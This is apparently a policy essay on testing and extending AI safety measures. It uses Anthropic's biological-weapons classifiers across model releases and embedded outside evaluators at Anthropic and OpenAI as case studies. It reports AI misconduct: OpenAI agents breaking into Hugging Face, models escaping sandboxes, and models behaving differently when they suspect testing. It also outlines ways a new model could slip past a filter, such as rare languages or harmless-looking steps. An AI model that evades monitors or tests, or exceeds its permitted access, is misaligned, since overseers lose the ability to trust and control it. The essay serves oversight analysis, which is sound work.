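A pilot tests a safety measure on sites as they are at the time, so its results may no longer apply if the sites change before the review ends. Nuclear operators faced this problem before AI developers did. At the NRC's 2011 briefing on the new fire rule, Paula Marino, a vice president at the utility Southern Nuclear, warned that the longer the agency took to review an application, the more likely the plant was to change in the meantime. The company might then have to resubmit the application, with an unknown effect on the schedule. NRC staff expected each review to take two years.

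A company waiting for approval therefore has a reason to put off improvements. Marino asked for a "self-approving change process" that would let plants make useful changes during a review without delaying it.

AI developers change their systems much faster. The first fire-protection pilot took nearly five years to produce an approval. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, released four models in the seven weeks to November 18, 2026. At that pace, it would release about seven more during even a three-month review, and more than 140 during a review as long as the pilot, though no developer is likely to keep up that pace for years.

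### The arithmetic of repeated releases

Suppose a safeguard that worked on one release has a 5 percent chance of failing on the next. If the releases are independent, the probability that it still works after ten releases is 0.95^10, or about 0.60. After 20 releases, the probability is about 0.36.

Releases aren't independent, though. Successive models share training data, methods and engineers, and attackers try the tricks that worked on the last version. Suppose the safeguard is either robust, so no release will defeat it, or fragile, so each release has a 10 percent chance of defeating it. If the two are equally likely, the chance of defeat at the first release is still 5 percent, but the chance of surviving ten releases is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9^10, or about 0.67. Each release the safeguard survives also raises the probability that it is robust.

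The error can also go the other way, because releases differ in size. If nine minor updates each have a 1 percent chance of defeating the safeguard and one major new model has a 41 percent chance, the average is again 5 percent. The safeguard's chance of surviving all ten is only 0.54, and most of the danger comes from the major model. A developer that spreads its testing evenly over the ten releases would test that model too little.

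The 5 percent figure is invented, and a developer can't find the real one just by counting releases. By the rule of three, it would need about 60 releases without a defeat to bring the upper bound down to 5 percent. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released three versions of its Fable model in five months of 2026. At that pace, 60 versions would take more than 12 years, and most of the evidence would concern models no longer in use.

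The developer has to measure, within each release, how well the old safeguard works on the new model. Before repairing anything, it can apply the safeguard unchanged, run a large set of test attacks, and record how many get through. If it makes the repairs first and records only the final test results, it won't learn how often a new model breaks an old safeguard.

### How a new model can defeat an unchanged filter

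The usual filter is a *classifier*, a separate AI model that reads requests and answers and blocks those it judges dangerous. A developer can leave the classifier alone and still lose protection by changing the main model:

- The new model may understand requests that the classifier doesn't recognize, such as those in a rare language.
- It may write dangerous answers in a form that the classifier seldom met in training.
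- It may be able to carry out long projects in many small steps, each of which looks harmless on its own.
- It may be good enough at a subject to give dangerous help where older models gave useless answers.

The last of these is the hardest to catch by testing the filter. The classifier still blocks everything on its list, so it gets a perfect score even though the list is now too short.

### A biological weapons filter from Opus 4 to Fable 5.2

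Anthropic has published enough about its protections against biological and chemical weapons misuse for readers to trace them across several models. The table shows the main steps for biology.

| Step | What changed | What Anthropic reported testing | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Narrow filter for biological weapons | Attacks on earlier classifiers and on versions close to release | Some false refusals; no figure |
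| Fable 5, June 2026 | Most biology and chemistry requests go to a weaker model | The model's ability in biology | All filters together act in under 5% of sessions |
| Fable 5, August 2026 | Retrained filter allows more everyday and medical questions | Whether the filter still caught harmful and dual-use research | About 85% fewer biology requests diverted |
| Fable 5.1, September 2026 | New model, same biological safeguards | The model's ability in biology and chemistry | No further change reported for biology |
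| Fable 5.2, November 2026 | New model, fewer blocks | The model's ability in biology | About 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1 |

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need the new protections, but could not rule it out. Its engineers wrote rules that sorted uses into forbidden, borderline and clearly allowed, generated example conversations from those rules, and trained classifiers on them. They used slower monitors afterward to detect what the classifiers had missed. Anthropic offered rewards to outsiders who found a way around the classifiers, and it exempted some users whose work it had vetted.

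The pilot and the extension used different models. Before the launch, invited testers attacked the classifiers protecting an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic then applied the protections to Opus 4 and continued the rewards program on that model.

The largest published test used a system less like the released product. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge in which people tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got answers to all eight, after an average of about 50 hours' work. But the challenge used earlier classifiers than Opus 4 did. The Opus 4 classifiers were smaller, covered biological weapons instead, and had a stricter limit on blocking harmless requests. The report warns that there is "no guarantee" that they were equally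 robust. Anthropic also tested versions close to release and found a small number of possible ways around them, for which it had fixes.

Anthropic published little about the drawbacks of this first filter. It expected false refusals to affect only a narrow range of requests and described the extra computing as moderate.

### When the old list became too short

In April 2026, Anthropic released a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a small group of organizations that defend software and infrastructure. It said it hoped to offer the same abilities to everyone once its safeguards were strong enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that this took less than three months. The limited release gave Anthropic time to improve the filters, but Anthropic could learn little from it about how they would hold up against hostile users, because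 it had picked users it trusted.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes Fable 5, the public version, and Mythos 5, the restricted one, as the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to the paper, Anthropic no longer trusted the narrow biology filter because the company was worried about well-resourced attackers and its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos-class models outperformed specialized protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task. This skill is useful for gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

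The old filter still worked, but Anthropic no longer knew whether the filter's list was long enough, so it diverted most biology and chemistry requests from Fable to Claude Opus 4.8, which answered them instead. This interim protection placed the burden on biologists and patients with harmless questions rather than on the public.

The same announcement reports that outsiders spent over 1,000 hours attacking the cybersecurity filter without finding a method that worked on every kind of request, although the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had made progress toward one. It gives no comparable figure for the biology filter. That filter may need less testing at its edges because it is so broad that almost any question about biology sets it off, but this argument weakens each time the developer narrows the filter.

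### What the block counts leave out

Anthropic first narrowed the classifier two months after launch. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. It then checked that the new version would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months.

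The 85 percent reduction is good news for users, but it doesn't measure safety. Suppose the June filter diverted 1,000 biology requests in an hour, ten of them dangerous, and the August filter diverts 150. If those 150 include all ten, the new filter catches the same dangerous requests while diverting fewer harmless ones. If they include only seven, it lets three dangerous requests through, yet the reduction is still 85 percent. Anthropic published no miss rate for either version, so outsiders can't tell which case is closer to what happened. It had reason to withhold some details, since a list of misses would help attackers, but a miss rate would reveal much less.

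The reports on later versions also leave this question open. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that biology blocks fell 40 percent from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 and that Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If both reductions applied to the same mix of requests, the November filter would block about nine requests for every 100 that the June filter blocked. Most of those requests were probably harmless, and Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research. Even so, the filter has changed so much that attack results from June would be weak evidence of how well the November filter resists attacks.

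Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, which makes it easier to measure how much the filters reduce performance for users. On the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports scores of 55.8 percent for Fable 5.1 and 60.9 percent for Mythos 5.1. On a science test, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 74.6 percent for Fable 5.2 and 75.3 percent for Mythos 5.2, a gap well within the test's margin of error. Because the tests differ, these results don't show that the filters' effect shrank between versions. Each gap also reflects all the filters combined.

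An average score also doesn't show which users a safeguard affects most. A programmer may never notice the biology filter, while a virologist can't use the model for most professional work unless admitted to Anthropic's access program for life scientists. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the company recently expanded that program.

The same comparison between the two versions doesn't work for misuse, because Mythos users have passed vetting. A low rate of misuse among them would not show that the filters are unnecessary for everyone else.

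### Retesting at each release

The simplest remedy is to rerun the tests on every release. If each release has a 5 percent chance of defeating the safeguard and the retest catches nine out of ten defeats, the chance of an unnoticed defeat falls to 0.5 percent per release. The chance of ten releases in a row without an unnoticed defeat rises from 60 percent to 95 percent.

Software can do much of this work. To have an 80 percent chance of noticing that a filter's miss rate has doubled from 1 to 2 percent, a developer needs about 2,300 dangerous test requests for each version, which is easy for software but far too many for human experts. The requests must also differ in substance, because rewording the same question mostly repeats the same test.

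Automatic tests also become outdated. If engineers train each new classifier on the attacks that beat the last one, the new classifier will pass a test made of those attacks but still miss new ones. The developer therefore needs a fixed set of test attacks to compare releases and a fresh set that the engineers have not seen.

Keeping a test fixed is difficult. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports results on a test of practical virology knowledge that the company had recently updated.

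| Model | Old version of the test | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Mythos 5 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Mythos 5.1 | Not given | 0.58 |

The update to the test reversed the order of the first two models. Anthropic reasonably considers the differences too small to matter, and all the scores are far above the human experts' average of 0.22. But a developer looking for a small change between releases could mistake a change in the test for a change in the model. The developer can measure the test's effect by running both versions on at least one release, as Anthropic did with two older models.

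The retests for Fable 5.1 also show that much of the work still needs people. Specialists in biology and chemistry tried to plan attacks with the model's help and rated how useful it was. The biologists' median rating was two out of four, meaning that the model saved an expert time and filled gaps in neighboring fields. Two of the chemists rated it as useful as Mythos 5, while a third gave it zero. With so few raters and such wide disagreement, the exercise could detect only a large jump in ability.

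Those tests measure what the model can do with its protections off. They help a developer decide how strong the filter should be, but they don't show whether it works. Most company policies focus on ability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a group that evaluates AI models, found that nine of 12 published policies specified when or how often to repeat evaluations. A developer could follow such a schedule without ever attacking the old filter on the new model.

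When releases come quickly, developers drop expensive tests first. Anthropic's system card says that when a new model does not advance the frontier, the company may skip trials that measure how much the model helps people, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. This makes sense for dangerous abilities, which a weaker model probably lacks, but less sense for safeguards, because a model can refuse less often than the last one without being more capable. Fable 5.1's underlying model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. This gives the separate classifier more answers to catch, though it may still catch them.

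Retests are also less informative if models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic says this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict. The problem affects tests of the main model much more than tests of the classifier, because the classifier can be tested on recorded conversations.

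### Changes agreed in advance

American medical device law has a formal version of what Marino wanted. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with a device. The plan lists the changes the manufacturer expects to make, and once the FDA approves it, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

The FDA's 2024 guidance for AI software in medical devices asks for three parts:

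1. A description of each planned change.
2. A protocol for making it, covering the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how the update will reach users.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

A company whose software looks for strokes in brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from a new brand of scanner. The plan could allow the update only if the software still finds at least 95 percent of the strokes in a fixed set of scans. If the company wants the software to look for tumors as well, it needs to file a new application, because that changes what the device is for.

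Such a plan would suit the classifier in an AI filter. The developer could retrain the classifier at any time, provided that the new version missed at most as many dangerous requests as the old one on both the fixed and the fresh tests. A plan could cover changes like the August update to Fable 5.

The main model is less suited to such a plan because its maker can't list everything that will change. Anthropic's models learned to make useful predictions about virus shells without being explicitly trained to, and a plan written a year earlier might not have mentioned that skill. At best, a plan could set a limit on ability, so that if a new model scores above a stated mark in biology, the plan lapses and a full review begins.

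Anthropic has marks of this kind for some tests. On two long virology tasks, the mark is 0.80, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. That result did not trigger a new review, because Anthropic already assumed that its models had passed the lower of its two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The higher threshold depends on whether a model can stand in for scarce experts, which is more a matter of judgment. In the Fable 5.2 tests, graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without the model, up from 8.4 days for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these results and agrees that the model falls short of the threshold, but asks what higher number would have crossed it. If a developer doesn't set that number in advance, it can always find a reason why the latest score isn't high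 enough.

A regulator could instead approve the developer's process and let the company approve individual versions. That avoids a queue of reviews, but a good process can still produce a bad version. The FDA's Pre-Cert pilot also showed how hard it is to judge different companies' processes by one method. Process approval would be safer if the regulator also picked some releases without warning and tested them itself.

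### Evidence with an expiry date

Anthropic periodically publishes a risk report covering all its models, and each new model's system card explains what has changed since the last report. This avoids much repetition, but the report can be out of date by the time a new model is released. The report behind the Fable 5.1 assessment described the company's models and actions as of July 15, 2026. Anthropic announced the retrained biology filter on August 7 and released Fable 5.1 with it on September 1. The system card says that Fable 5.1 has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5 and refers readers to the risk report for why the remaining risk is low. "Same" must mean the same kind of protection here, because the filter had changed since Fable 5's launch.

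Judging each model by comparison with the last can also carry an error forward. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, compared that model with Fable 5, which the company had judged to pose a very low risk of acting harmfully on its own. By September, Anthropic had raised its rating of that risk from very low to low because of incidents during cybersecurity tests. Any conclusion that relied on the earlier rating then needed review.

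Mowshowitz worries that a developer that reports only the changes can explain away each small one and keep relying on an old argument for too long. He was writing about the same risk of harmful behavior, but the concern also applies to misuse. If each release is 10 percent more dangerous than the last and every reviewer calls that a minor change, the tenth is 2.6 times as dangerous as the starting point. Comparing every release with a fixed baseline, as well as with its predecessor, would show the total increase.

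With an expiry date, everyone knows when a result stops counting. Not every claim expires with every release, so sorting claims by what they depend on keeps the work manageable. A list of these claims for a hypothetical biology filter might look like this.

| Claim | Expires when |
|---|---|
| The filter recognizes dangerous requests | The classifier changes, or after 90 days |
| The filter recognizes dangerous answers | The classifier or the main model changes, or after 90 days |
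| The list of blocked topics is long enough | The main model gets better at biology |
| The weaker model's replacement answer is safe | The weaker model or its own filter changes |
| Few harmless requests are blocked | The classifier, the product or the mix of users changes |

The 90-day period is there because attackers keep learning even when the developer changes nothing. The weaker model, which answers blocked requests, is easy to overlook. Between June and August, Anthropic changed that model for biology questions from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, so the safety of a blocked request came to depend on Opus 5. On the updated virology test, Opus 5 scored only slightly below Mythos 5.1. Anthropic maintains that Opus 5 can give an attacker less help than Mythos 5.1, but that test alone would not establish this.

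If claims expire every few weeks, staff may start copying the old result onto a new form instead of retesting. A shorter list of claims that staff actually retest is more useful than a long list they renew without testing.

### Pausing releases

A developer can also stop releasing models until it has enough evidence. In the case of Fable 5, a US export control directive forced a pause. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, 2026, three days after the launch. When it brought Fable 5 back, it added a new classifier that flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*.

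A suspension removes the model from customers who may have started to depend on it. A pause in new releases is less disruptive, but it leaves the current version and its faults in use. Neither produces evidence by itself, so a pause is useful if the developer has a specific test to finish and will act on the result. For example, it might wait three weeks for attack tests. If the developer says only that it will wait until it is confident, the pause may end whenever a competitor releases something.

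Developers can avoid some of the delay by testing a model while they are still training it. Anthropic ran part of its biology testing for Mythos 5.1 on an earlier version that hadn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, because refusals would have hidden what the model could do. Anthropic described that version as representative. Testing early saves weeks, but it brings back the original problem on a smaller scale because the tested version isn't the released one. A short check on the final version can show whether the two still match.

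### What a fast rollback can't undo

Software developers have a good reply to much of this. They can give a new filter to 1 percent of users, measure the result the same day and restore the old version within hours, which nobody can do with a new reactor design. In a product with 10 million sessions a day, that group has 100,000 sessions. If the new filter blocks 6 percent of them instead of 5, it will produce about 1,000 extra blocks, far more than chance could explain. For false refusals, slow answers and crashes, a staged release is better than a long review because it measures how the product works for its actual users.

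Fast repair also helps against some attackers. Anthropic estimated in its 2025 safeguards report that it could often fix a weakness in the classifiers in one to ten days, though a fundamental flaw might take weeks or months. It expected people trying to build a weapon to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a fix within ten days would stop many of them partway.

Suppose one release in 20 defeats the filter, releases come every 11 weeks, and the developer takes 20 days to notice a defeat and 10 to repair it. The filter is then ineffective for 30 days in a little over four years, or about 2 percent of the time, which would be an excellent record for most kinds of harm.

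The calculation depends on someone noticing the fault. As with CrowdStrike's updates, a small first group mainly reveals faults that affect everyone. If a product has 20 determined attackers and 1 percent of its users get the new version, there is an 82 percent chance that none of the 20 is in that group. Even if one is, an attacker who gets past the filter has no reason to report it, and the harm may not appear until long after the developer has extended the filter to everyone.

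Rollback also can't take back information that someone has already copied, such as the missing step in a dangerous procedure. Restoring the old filter protects only against people who try later. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that its protections were weaker against attackers who need only a little help, and a ten-day repair is least likely to stop those attackers.

A rival company can also train its own model on a released model's answers, a practice called distillation. The copy may have much of the original's ability but none of its safeguards. The developer can withdraw its own model in an hour, but this has no effect on the distilled copy or on a stolen copy of the original.

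A staged release to customers does not reduce harm a model causes inside the company before release, while engineers are training it or using it for their own work. In 2026, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all of its most capable models' reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards.

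## Extending a measure from one AI developer to the others

An AI developer can extend a safeguard to all its own products, but it can't make its rivals do the same. Even so, the use of embedded evaluators is spreading between rivals. An *embedded evaluator* is an outsider who works inside an AI developer, sees its internal systems and reports on its safety. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had taken in six, and a month later OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organizations.

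### Why evaluators moved inside

Until recently, outsiders usually tested a model in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research, a testing group, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model.

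The debate changed in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Apollo Research argues that testing the final version could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Three outside researchers investigated afterward. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which often missed key details or got them wrong.

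A second exercise at OpenAI ran from July 21 to August 11. METR and Redwood Research, two safety nonprofits, each sent one researcher to test the company's system for monitoring its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI staff accompanied them on site and their devices never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. The researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. They found several new weaknesses, which is some evidence that inside access is useful.

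On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow AI progress and proposed embedded evaluators as the first step. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, also promised evaluators "employee-like access". UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI as signatories to a White House agreement on independent evaluations.

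### Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the METR arrangement on October 15. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16. The table compares what each group can examine.

| Evaluator | Subject | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The company's risks, incidents and practices | Internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors; conversations with staff | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
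| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Agreed claims, models and periods only; staff approved by OpenAI |
| METR at OpenAI | Unwanted behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model saved during training, and records of that run | That run only |
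| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's tests of model behavior | A handful of models, including at least one unreleased; selected tests and transcripts | OpenAI decides on any further access |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Internal models and systems | Details not announced |

Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to METR's team as they would to a colleague who works on the same risks. At OpenAI, Apollo Research can suggest interviewees, but OpenAI selects them. If an employee outside that group approaches the evaluators, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who wants to report a hidden problem may decide that reporting it isn't worth the risk.

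The companies also differ on publication. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require cuts in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified. At OpenAI, Apollo Research will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo Research can't publish something it learned only from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a weekend, for example, Apollo Research would need logs that show this or OpenAI's confirmation. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo Research can report the refusal. The confirmation rule keeps rumors out of the report, but it also gives OpenAI some control over evidence that only its staff can provide.

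Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, set out its own conditions in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It has six weeks from early December, takes no payment from OpenAI, and will report which requests for access OpenAI refused. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can send them to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The public therefore won't get results on the models that Apollo Research's argument for embedding was mostly about.

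OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors' findings are published, according to the principles reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A short delay makes sense if a report would show attackers how to get around a monitor. But the delay needs a fixed end date, or a company could postpone an embarrassing report by fixing the problem slowly.

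Anthropic's other evaluators have much weaker rights than METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers. Evaluators in the first, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval. Only METR is in the third, so comparing METR's access at Anthropic with Transluce's at OpenAI means comparing Anthropic's most generous terms with a six-week trial.

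OpenAI's agreements fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects its relationships with the assessors to deepen. By December 4, Apollo Research was saying OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). The article says the limits could leave Apollo unable to tell whether models can act against users.

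The measure changed as it spread. If Apollo Research finds few problems in OpenAI's models, the models may be well behaved, or the evaluators may have been unable to look in the right places. Ontario's hospitals had a similar problem when they adopted the surgical checklist but not everything that had accompanied it in the trial.

### What a review of the first case would have to show

As of early December 2026, Anthropic's arrangement has been public for only seven weeks, and nobody appears to have published a review of whether it works. METR's reports assess Anthropic, but a review of the arrangement would also have to assess METR's work there.

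The reviewers would first want to know whether embedded evaluators find important problems that the company and ordinary outside testers miss. To test this, someone outside both organizations could borrow from fault injection and plant ten problems in Anthropic's records, such as a missing test result or a gap in monitoring, then see how many the evaluators notice. This is a better measure than counting the evaluators' discoveries, because a safe company has fewer problems to find. If the evaluators found all ten, the 95 percent upper bound on their miss rate for problems of that kind would be 26 percent. A second team could search for the same problems under terms like OpenAI's, which would show how much the embedded evaluators' wider access adds.

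Then the reviewers would check what Anthropic did about the findings. The researchers who tested the monitoring system at OpenAI were told that the company had patched the weaknesses in its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches. A regulator that wants to require embedded evaluators needs to know that findings lead to repairs and that someone outside the company has checked those repairs.

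The public also has to be able to judge the reports. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, is a high-access assessment of how much AI speeds up research at the company. METR states its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative for them, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR listed what it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know how much is missing. But they still have to trust METR's interpretation, and METR says that much of the removed evidence could be read in more than one way.

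A second evaluator with access to the removed evidence could say whether it supports METR's conclusions. Readers would have a better reason to accept those conclusions if both teams reached them separately. Disagreement would show that the result depends on who is embedded, which is important to know before five other companies hire five different groups.

Finally, the review would have to count the drawbacks, including staff time, leaks, and any sign that employees write less down because outsiders might read it. At six evaluators per company, the six signatories of the White House agreement would need 36. Few people have the skills, and an evaluator who has seen one company's secrets can't easily move to a rival. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR's team at Anthropic is already kept separate even from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic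 on other projects.

This could show whether embedded evaluators detect problems and get them fixed, and a regulator could reasonably act on that. It would not show that they prevent disasters, because disasters are too rare at six companies for an effect to be measurable.

### Voluntary adoption

Voluntary adoption has been quick. OpenAI signed its agreements about nine weeks after Amodei's proposal, much faster than a legislature would have acted. But each company sets its own terms. OpenAI presents its pilots as meeting its commitments under the White House agreement. Mowshowitz considers this plausible, but the pilots don't meet Altman's broader promise. A loosely worded pledge lets a company adopt the least demanding version of a measure and still claim to have kept the pledge.

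The companies least willing to take part can also stay out, and they may be the ones that most need watching. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* carries a Reuters report that both Anthropic and OpenAI at first sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Anthropic later became more open, but a company under less public pressure might not.

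### An industry body

American nuclear companies set up their own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Its teams, which include staff on loan from other plants, inspect each plant about every two years and rate it in private. The industry's mutual insurer considers the ratings when it sets premiums, so a plant with a bad rating pays more.

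The companies had strong reasons to cooperate. Another serious accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them, and most sold power in regional monopolies, so a company lost few customers by helping another. The NRC could also order plants to shut down, as it did in 1987 at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, where operators were still sleeping on duty after years of criticism from the institute.

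Airlines compete for customers, yet they share a good deal of safety information. A crash can frighten passengers away from every airline, and many airlines fly the same aircraft, so when one finds a fault, the others benefit from knowing about it. Pilots can also report mistakes to a confidential program run by NASA, which can't punish them. The program's records showed how the ground-proximity alarms performed.

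AI developers have fewer of these advantages. They sell similar products to the same customers, so one company may gain when another has an accident. Their models differ, and they keep the details secret. They haven't agreed on a scale for rating a company's safety, and no American regulator licenses AI developers the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, lets companies exchange safety research, but it doesn't inspect its members.

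Developers' shared interest may be growing, because the Hugging Face break-in was OpenAI's accident but increased the pressure on the whole industry. An AI industry body could start with tasks that reveal few secrets, such as writing a standard contract for evaluators and a common form for reporting incidents. It would be a mistake to make judging its members its main job until a regulator can act on a bad rating.

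### Contracts and insurance

A large customer can demand a safety measure without waiting for a law. A government department or bank could buy only from developers that have an embedded evaluator with at least a specified level of access. If several large customers put the same requirement in their contracts, most developers would probably accept it.

Card companies' contracts require large shops to pass a yearly security assessment, and each shop hires its own assessor. The retailer Target passed in September 2013, and about two months later thieves began stealing the details of some 40 million cards from its tills. The contracts made the assessment widespread, but a pass showed only that an assessor had been satisfied on a particular date. For an AI model, the evidence from an assessment may be out of date once the developer releases the next version.

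Customers also mainly demand protection for themselves. A bank cares whether a model leaks its data and has less reason to pay for protection against a biological weapon. Insurers could charge less for developers with embedded evaluators, but they set prices using past losses and have almost no loss data for AI catastrophes. A very large disaster would also bankrupt a developer before it paid for all the damage, so developers have less reason to buy enough insurance. Contracts and insurance are therefore better suited to frequent, moderate harms.

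### What the laws allow

Law can reach companies that refuse everything else. The table summarizes three laws that cover the largest developers.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Outside evaluators | A trial at one developer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025; Commission enforcement since August 2026 | The Act requires evaluation of the riskiest models; a voluntary code asks for independent evaluators, with exceptions | The Commission can examine one company's model, but to check compliance or investigate risks |
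| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers must disclose how they use outside evaluators but need not use any | No provision |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025; takes effect in January 2027 | No duty to embed any | No provision |

The European law gives the regulator the most direct access. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and ask for access to the source code. It can also restrict a model's sale, or fine the company up to the greater of €15 million and 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. National authorities can run supervised trials of new AI systems, called *sandboxes*, but companies apply to join them. None of these powers lets the Commission place permanent evaluators in one company as an experiment.

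California's law relies mainly on disclosure. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish its plan for handling catastrophic risks and report any critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's law is similar but allows 72 hours for incident reports. A regulator could use those reports to see where embedded evaluators are most needed, but neither law lets the regulator place evaluators inside a developer.

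California can also apply pressure through the courts. The state sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The suit might end in a settlement that requires embedded evaluators at OpenAI. That would be a kind of pilot at one developer, though OpenAI would have been chosen for its bad record and would have strong reason to be defensive.

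To run a proper pilot, a regulator would need the power to choose two or three developers, place evaluators with them for a fixed period, and obtain the information it needs. The FDA lacked that last power in its software pilot and had to rely on what companies volunteered. The law should also require the regulator to publish a review before it extends the measure, and let the trial lapse if no review appears. Until a law does this, a regulator can use volunteers, as the NRC did for its fire rule, and then look carefully for ways they differ from the other developers.

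### Singapore's pilot with many companies

Singapore has tried outside testing at many organizations at once. In February 2025, a government-backed foundation called AI Verify and the country's media and technology regulator started the Global AI Assurance Pilot. It paired 17 organizations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The organizations came from ten industries, including health care and finance. The testers examined finished applications, such as a hospital's tool for summarizing medical reports, rather than the underlying models.

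The organizers' report, published that May, mostly concerned how to test:

- Testers should start from the harm that matters in the particular application, since a general test of a model may miss it.
- They should expect to create their own test data, because suitable data rarely exists.
- They should examine the steps inside an application as well as its final answer. A tool that summarizes patients' records may have searched the wrong file.
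- They can use another AI model to grade the results, but people need to check its grades.

The pilot was an installation trial. It showed that companies and outside testers could work together, and what got in their way, but it had no comparison group to show whether testing reduced harm. The participants volunteered, so site selection bias is likely. In July 2025, Singapore turned the pilot into a permanent program, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which continues to match companies with testers. Singapore also drafted a starter kit of tests for other companies, but did not make the testing compulsory.

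That was a sensible next step on this evidence, because advice on creating test data costs little to follow and does little harm if it is wrong. Singapore would have needed much better evidence to order every company to hire a tester. The pilot is also weak evidence about embedding people at a rival laboratory, because a company that lets a tester examine its customer service tool exposes far fewer secrets than one that opens its training records.

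### Can a pilot work among so few rivals?

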